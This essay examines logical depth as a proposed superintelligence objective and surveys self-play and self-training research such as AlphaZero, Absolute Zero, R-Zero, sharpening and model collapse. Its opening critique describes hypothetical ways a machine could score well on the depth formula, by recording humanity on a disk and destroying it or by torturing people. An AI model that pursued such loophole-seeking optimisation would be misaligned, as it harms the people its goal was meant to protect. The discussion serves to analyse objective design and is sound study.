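The 2014 LessWrong post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* proposed depth as a goal for a machine powerful enough to achieve almost anything. It followed a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of such machines. The aim was a formula that would keep the machine from wiping out humanity, without anyone having to write down what people value.

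Let u describe the universe at some future time, let h describe humanity when the machine starts, and let D(u/h) be the depth of u for someone who already has h. The first formula was D(u/h)/D(u). After objections, the author agreed that the mathematics was wrong. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* replaced it with

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

which rewards a low D(u/h) where the first formula had rewarded a high one. The new goal is to make human history save as much work as possible in computing the future.

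The author compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life has continued for a few thousand years. In the other, the machine has covered the Earth with crystals that power a spreading gray goo. Someone who has h can compute the first future by continuing from where humanity left off, which saves a lot of work. For the second, h saves almost nothing, so g is close to zero. The author wanted h to include human DNA, brains and culture, so that it would contain human values somewhere even if nobody could say where. He or she claimed only that g would preserve humanity, not that it would create a utopia.

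One commenter replied that the machine would hash h over and over, scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse, and fill the universe with the result. The result would be easier to compute with h than without it, but it would contain no people. The author answered that it mattered whether the hashed string was incompressible. This does matter, because an incompressible string is shallow, but a machine could avoid the problem by making the result much longer than the shortest description of h.

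The slow growth law makes the proposal look even weaker. One way to compute u is to compute h and continue from there, so D(u) is at most about D(h) + D(u/h), with some allowance in the significance levels. A rough version of this inequality appeared in the first discussion. It means g(u) can't be much larger than D(h), however the future turns out. But a universe containing only a stored copy of h would already reach that limit, since its depth would be D(h) and computing it from h would only require copying. The machine could therefore record humanity on a disk, destroy the original and score as well as if it had let people live for another million years.

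Other commenters raised objections that don't depend on the formula. One pointed out that if people produce the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, the machine would create many people and torture them. Another observed that the proposal relies almost entirely on h, because anyone who could specify everything important about humanity could tell the machine to preserve that, and depth would add little. The author replied that listing everything that might matter is easier than working out what is essential. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the goal needs depth.

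The most widely applicable objection came from a commenter who asked whether the formula would rank a future in which they stubbed their toe a minute from now below one in which they didn't. If it can't rank two outcomes as simple as these, nobody can test it on a weak AI first, because a weak AI that followed it wouldn't make anyone's life better. The only test would be to give it to a very powerful machine. The author replied that the aim was to preserve human existence, and that humanity survives even though people stub their toes all the time. The commenter thought preserving humanity was harder than ranking two easily described outcomes, because the formula would have to rank humanity's survival above every alternative a powerful and inventive machine might find.

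### Tests that fit inside a program

A self-rewriting program needs a way to distinguish useful results from those that merely took a long time to compute. For example, it can solve a problem by trying every candidate answer only if it can test whether an answer is right. Without a test, it can print all the candidates but has no basis for choosing one.

A proof checker tests a mathematical proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker, and it can quickly check a proof that would take far too long to find by blind search. But it only establishes that a theorem is true. A program could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on forever, and every proof would pass. Somebody therefore has to specify which theorems are wanted. Hutter's algorithm and the Gödel machine do this by searching for proofs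 that a change will save time or serve a stated goal, so any proof they find also establishes that the result is useful for that goal.

Games are almost as convenient, because the rules determine who has won. If a new version of a program wins 550 of 1,000 games against the old one, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good players would produce a result at least that favorable to the new version in fewer than one in a thousand such matches, assuming no draws. But beating the previous version doesn't guarantee progress. In rock paper scissors, a program that always plays paper beats one that always plays rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so three successive versions can each beat the one before and the third can be the same as the original. Testing each version against many earlier ones would expose this.

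Any fixed test can also reward luck. Suppose a program writes 10,000 successors that all guess at random, and gives each the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will get about 56% right, but would score about 50% on a new set of questions. Where the rules are known, as in arithmetic or games, a closed program can generate as many new questions as it needs. But for questions about the outside world, it has only the answers it started with.

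Bennett's ephemeris needs both kinds of test. A closed program can find errors in the arithmetic by repeating the calculation, but checking whether the planets are where the table puts them requires a telescope. Newton's laws give a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than they predict. Astronomers discovered this discrepancy by observation, but a program given only Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions could not have found it by recalculating the table.

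Tests in the world are often slow, and each provides little information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, and for a new drug that bit can take years. A closed program can't receive even that bit. It could test its drugs in a simulator instead and keep the ones that score best. But if the simulator is wrong about how the liver breaks them down, the program will get better at designing drugs for the simulated liver instead of a real one.

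## What self-play and self-training experiments show

AlphaZero had a perfect test of who had won, because the rules of a board game determine the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what else its designers gave it for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They matched the shape of its neural network to the grid of the board, used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of randomness added to its play, and counted very long chess and shogi games as draws. They also reused settings from an earlier Go program. AlphaZero had no human games to study, no opening book and no endgame tables.

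Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore. It then picks a move with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. After the game, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to those of the search and its estimate closer to the actual result. The network learns to produce in one evaluation what previously took 800 simulations, and the next search starts from better guesses.

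For chess, this took 44 million games and nine hours. About 5,000 of Google's specialized processors generated the games, and another 64 trained the network. One processor would have needed about five years to generate the same games. At 40 milliseconds a move, the 5,000 processors could make about four billion moves in nine hours and simulate about three trillion continuations.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and it lost none of the 100 games they played once training ended. In that match, the programs had one minute a move and ran on different hardware. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a summary of the final evaluation, reports a later match of 1,000 games with longer, tournament-style time limits. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It also won further matches that started from common human openings, and one against a version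 of Stockfish with a strong opening book.

Apart from its random choices, AlphaZero was a closed program. The information ceiling did not stop it from becoming one of the strongest players in the world. But Silver's team trained a separate network for each game, and each network learned only what follows from that game's rules. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 text on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

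### Why the usual measures miss the gain

Suppose the rules, the training code and a fixed random seed fit into one megabyte. This program and the number of training steps determine the trained weights. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, a number that takes about 28 bits to specify, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the final weights is at most 8,000,028 bits plus a constant. Their Shannon entropy is zero because the seed is fixed.

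Real random numbers would make both figures larger without making them more informative. The starting weights would be almost incompressible, so K would be near its maximum before the network had played a game. The entropy of the final weights could not exceed the entropy of all the random choices in training. A faulty run that never improved the network could score just as high on both measures. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to make this point, arguing that it would clearly be wrong to conclude that the network had learned almost nothing.

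If the time limit t is shorter than the training run, however, K^t of the weights could be as large as the space they take up, although nobody has proved that no short program can produce them within the limit. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, but the computation stored in its network let it pick out the promising ones.

### Tasks that a model writes for itself

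Language models have no single set of rules to learn from, but code offers something similar, because running a program shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own programming exercises, solve them and train on the results.

Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so that 3 gives 7. In a deduction exercise, the model gets the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7. In an abduction exercise, it gets the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces 7. In an induction exercise, it gets some input-output pairs and a short description and has to write a program that also works on pairs it wasn't given. The Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice, rejects it if it fails or gives different outputs, and later checks the model's answers.

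The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For writing an exercise, it gets 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed. It therefore gets 7/8 for an exercise that it solves one time in eight. This favors exercises that are hard but possible for the model at its current level.

The model was tested on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which it had trained on during self-play. After self-play, the accuracy of a coding model with seven billion parameters rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. The average of the two rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Among comparable models trained on problems that people had collected, the best used 57,000 problems and averaged 48.6%. Some of the tests are small. On one competition with 30 problems, the rise from 6.7% to 20% means four more correct answers. But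 on a set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 54% to 72.6%.

"Zero data" here means no data after pretraining, when the model learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The system started with the pretrained weights and one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the system would have worked without that program. A closed program could contain the weights and a Python interpreter, so the system could be closed after pretraining. Its information ceiling would be very high, though, because K(P_0) would include whatever pretraining had put into the weights.

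The results depended heavily on the starting model. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion, but by only 3.2 for a weaker model with eight billion from another family. Self-play raised the general-purpose version of the seven-billion model from 39.8% to 46.8%, almost the same score as the developers' instruction-tuned version (46.7%). This suggests that some of the gain came from making existing ability easier to use.

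### When no program can check the answer

An interpreter can't check the answers to most questions, so researchers have tried several substitutes. Methods described as data-free can still depend heavily on outside sources. *Socratic-Zero* (2025), for example, uses a fixed large language model to judge answers and write new problems. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Zero, which relies on a vote among the model's own answers, and SPICE, which takes questions and reference answers from documents. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge model trains alongside the model that writes and answers the questions.

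| Method | What checks the answers | What it receives besides the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | One trivial program |
| R-Zero | A majority vote among the model's own answers | Nothing |
| J-Zero | A judge model that also trains | The judge's starting weights |
| Socratic-Zero | A fixed language model | That model's judgments and new problems |
| SPICE | Reference answers from documents | The documents |

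Of these systems, R-Zero is the closest to a closed system without a reliable test, and it deteriorates. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 of R-Zero's mathematics questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether they made sense. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero tries to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard by keeping only those on which between 30% and 80% of the model's answers agree. But questions with no right answer also tend to produce disagreement, and by the fifth round only about 28% of the questions that passed this filter were valid.

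These figures depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment, but a training experiment is consistent with them. The researchers compared two sets of 1,273 questions each, with the same 766 valid questions in both. One set included the other 507 questions as R-Zero had written them, and the second included repaired versions. The researchers concluded that invalid questions contribute to the model's decline.

In *J-Zero*, a model trained with a fixed judge stopped improving once it reached the judge's level, because the judge could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. When the judge trained too, the model kept improving for ten rounds, whereas earlier methods without data leveled off within two. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, found little or no gain after the second round. According to *SPADE* (2026), PasoDoble got past the point where R-Zero levels off, but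 it drew on a store of pretraining knowledge.

*G-Zero* (2026) makes the bolder claim that a model can improve at open-ended tasks using only feedback it calculates itself. Such improvement would conflict with the information ceiling only if the model ended up with information it didn't have before.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that training on a model's own answers can't create information the model lacks, but suggest that it makes existing knowledge quicker to reach. A language model can easily calculate how probable it considers an answer, but finding its most probable answer can take an infeasibly long search. They use the term "sharpening" for training that makes a model give its highest-rated answers more often.

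In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers from the model, kept the most probable one and trained the model on it. They did not use an answer key for this training. The pretrained weights and the questions came from outside the self-training process.

The results table compares the trained models with the originals when those took the most probable next word at each step. For Phi3.5-Mini, a small model, the relative gain in accuracy was 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school arithmetic problems. For Mistral-7B, it was 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of almost six points. These gains probably overstate the typical improvement, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task on which picking the best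 of 50 answers had already worked well, and they reported the best version saved during training. Choosing that version required the correct answers, which supplied a few bits of outside information.

Even before training, the model and the question determine the most probable answer. A short program with unlimited time could find it by comparing every possible answer, so the answer's K, given the model and the question, is only a constant. Training changes the time needed to find it. If training fully replaced a choice among 50 answers, it would cut that time by a factor of 50, which saves about 5.6 bits on the scale of Levin's Kt.

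Sharpening can only work with answers that the model sometimes gives. Let y* be the most probable answer to question x, and let π(y*|x) be the probability that the model gives it. Huang and colleagues define

C = the average of 1/π(y*|x) over the questions,

and prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples required grows in proportion to C, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the model gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts, finding it takes about 1,000 samples. If the probability is 2^(−100), sampling won't find it. They also show that a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this cost for some simple classes of models.

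In their experiments, 50 samples nearly always included a correct answer for most combinations of model and task. On questions with four choices, this is weak evidence that the model could already find the answer, because 50 random guesses would all miss less than once in a million tries. It is stronger evidence on competition mathematics, where guessing rarely works.

The most probable answer may also be wrong. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Perfect sharpening would make it wrong every time. A Python interpreter used as a checker would reward the right answer, however rare it was. Training with such a checker can also go beyond what the original model would find by sampling. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It would find the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts. If training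 on easier exercises raised its success on each step to one in two, it would find the solution about once in 32 attempts.

Huang and colleagues cite work showing that training can't generally replace computation that has to be done step by step. A model can draw 50 answers at the same time, but it has to write a long chain of reasoning one step after another, so a sharpened model may still have to write out its reasoning.

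### What causes model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also make the model worse, an effect called model collapse. Zenil, whose 2026 theorem describes the process, summarizes an earlier study of simple statistical models, language models and image generators in which each model learned from the previous one's output. Variety disappeared quickly, starting with the rarest kinds of output. Zenil adds that later studies found that real data can mitigate collapse if they keep accumulating fast enough.

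A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a system keeps its old data. Suppose the model is a bell curve fitted to 100 real measurements. It produces 100 new numbers, the next curve is fitted only to those, and so on. Each fit reduces the expected variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are, by 1%. After 500 rounds, it is less than 1% of the original, and the model produces almost the same number every time.

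Now suppose each round adds its 100 numbers to all the earlier ones, including the real measurements. In round t, the new numbers make up only 1/t of the collection, and the expected variance falls by a factor of

1 − 1/(100t²).

Multiplying these factors over infinitely many rounds gives about 0.984, so on average the variance never falls by more than 2%. The share of real data still falls towards zero, which shows that this decline alone does not cause collapse. A closed program can keep the real data it started with, though it can't collect more.

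Keeping the old data prevents collapse in this example but doesn't improve the model, because nothing selects good output over bad. The interpreter does this selecting in Absolute Zero, while the vote in R-Zero does it badly. The R-Zero result resembles the failure Zenil worries about, in which a learned verifier deteriorates along with the model.

Sharpening, like collapse, reduces the entropy of a model's output. This can help with a mathematics problem that has one right answer, but it would be a drawback for someone who wants ten different story ideas.

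### Self-play from random weights

All the language models above started with what they had learned from human writing. Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead started two networks with random weights. One writes programs for a universal Turing machine, which runs them to produce sequences of bytes, and the other learns to predict those sequences. The first learns to write programs whose output is useful for training the second.

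The researchers then tested the predictor on several kinds of natural data that neither network had trained on. Its prediction error followed a predictable trend as they used more compute for self-play, but that doesn't mean the predictor is already good. Cowsik and Dolev call the work a proof of concept. They chose both the networks' design and the test data.

This system would be closed and could start from a short program if a pseudorandom generator made its random choices. Its results fit the distinction between general skill at prediction and knowledge of the world. Legg's short predictor, which learns every sequence that isn't extremely slow to compute, shows that general skill needs few bits. Self-play can train a network to find patterns that many programs produce, and some of these also occur in natural data. But it can't teach the network which words people use for a river or who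 won an election.

### The depth of a trained network

Nobody appears to have measured the logical depth of a trained network, so the idea that training adds depth is still a conjecture. The slow growth law gives an upper limit on that depth. If AlphaZero's starting program was shallow, the depth of its final weights, measured at a slightly higher significance level, can't be much greater than the number of steps in its training run.

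No program can calculate the logical depth of every network, or of every string in general. Chaitin's theorem generally rules out proving that a network is shallow, and proving that one is deep requires a search that is already impractical for a string of 1,000 bits.

Logical depth is also a property of one exact set of weights. If someone found a way to train an equally strong chess player in a minute, that player would probably have different weights, and the logical depth of AlphaZero's network would stay the same. So we couldn't learn the least computation needed for a given level of play by measuring the network's depth.

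In a blog post, Jukic treats a network's training compute as a sign of its logical depth and suggests that powerful networks come from a deep training environment and a lot of computation within it. He calls these applications "very loose", and they are best read as an analogy, because a year of training would add no depth if a faulty setting kept the weights from changing.

Jukic also suggests that fully interpreting a network would take at least as much computing as training it, because logical depth can't be bypassed. This doesn't follow from Bennett's theory, because depth measures the work of producing the weights, and someone interpreting a network already has them. Interpretation may still take a great deal of computing, but the slow growth law doesn't determine how much.
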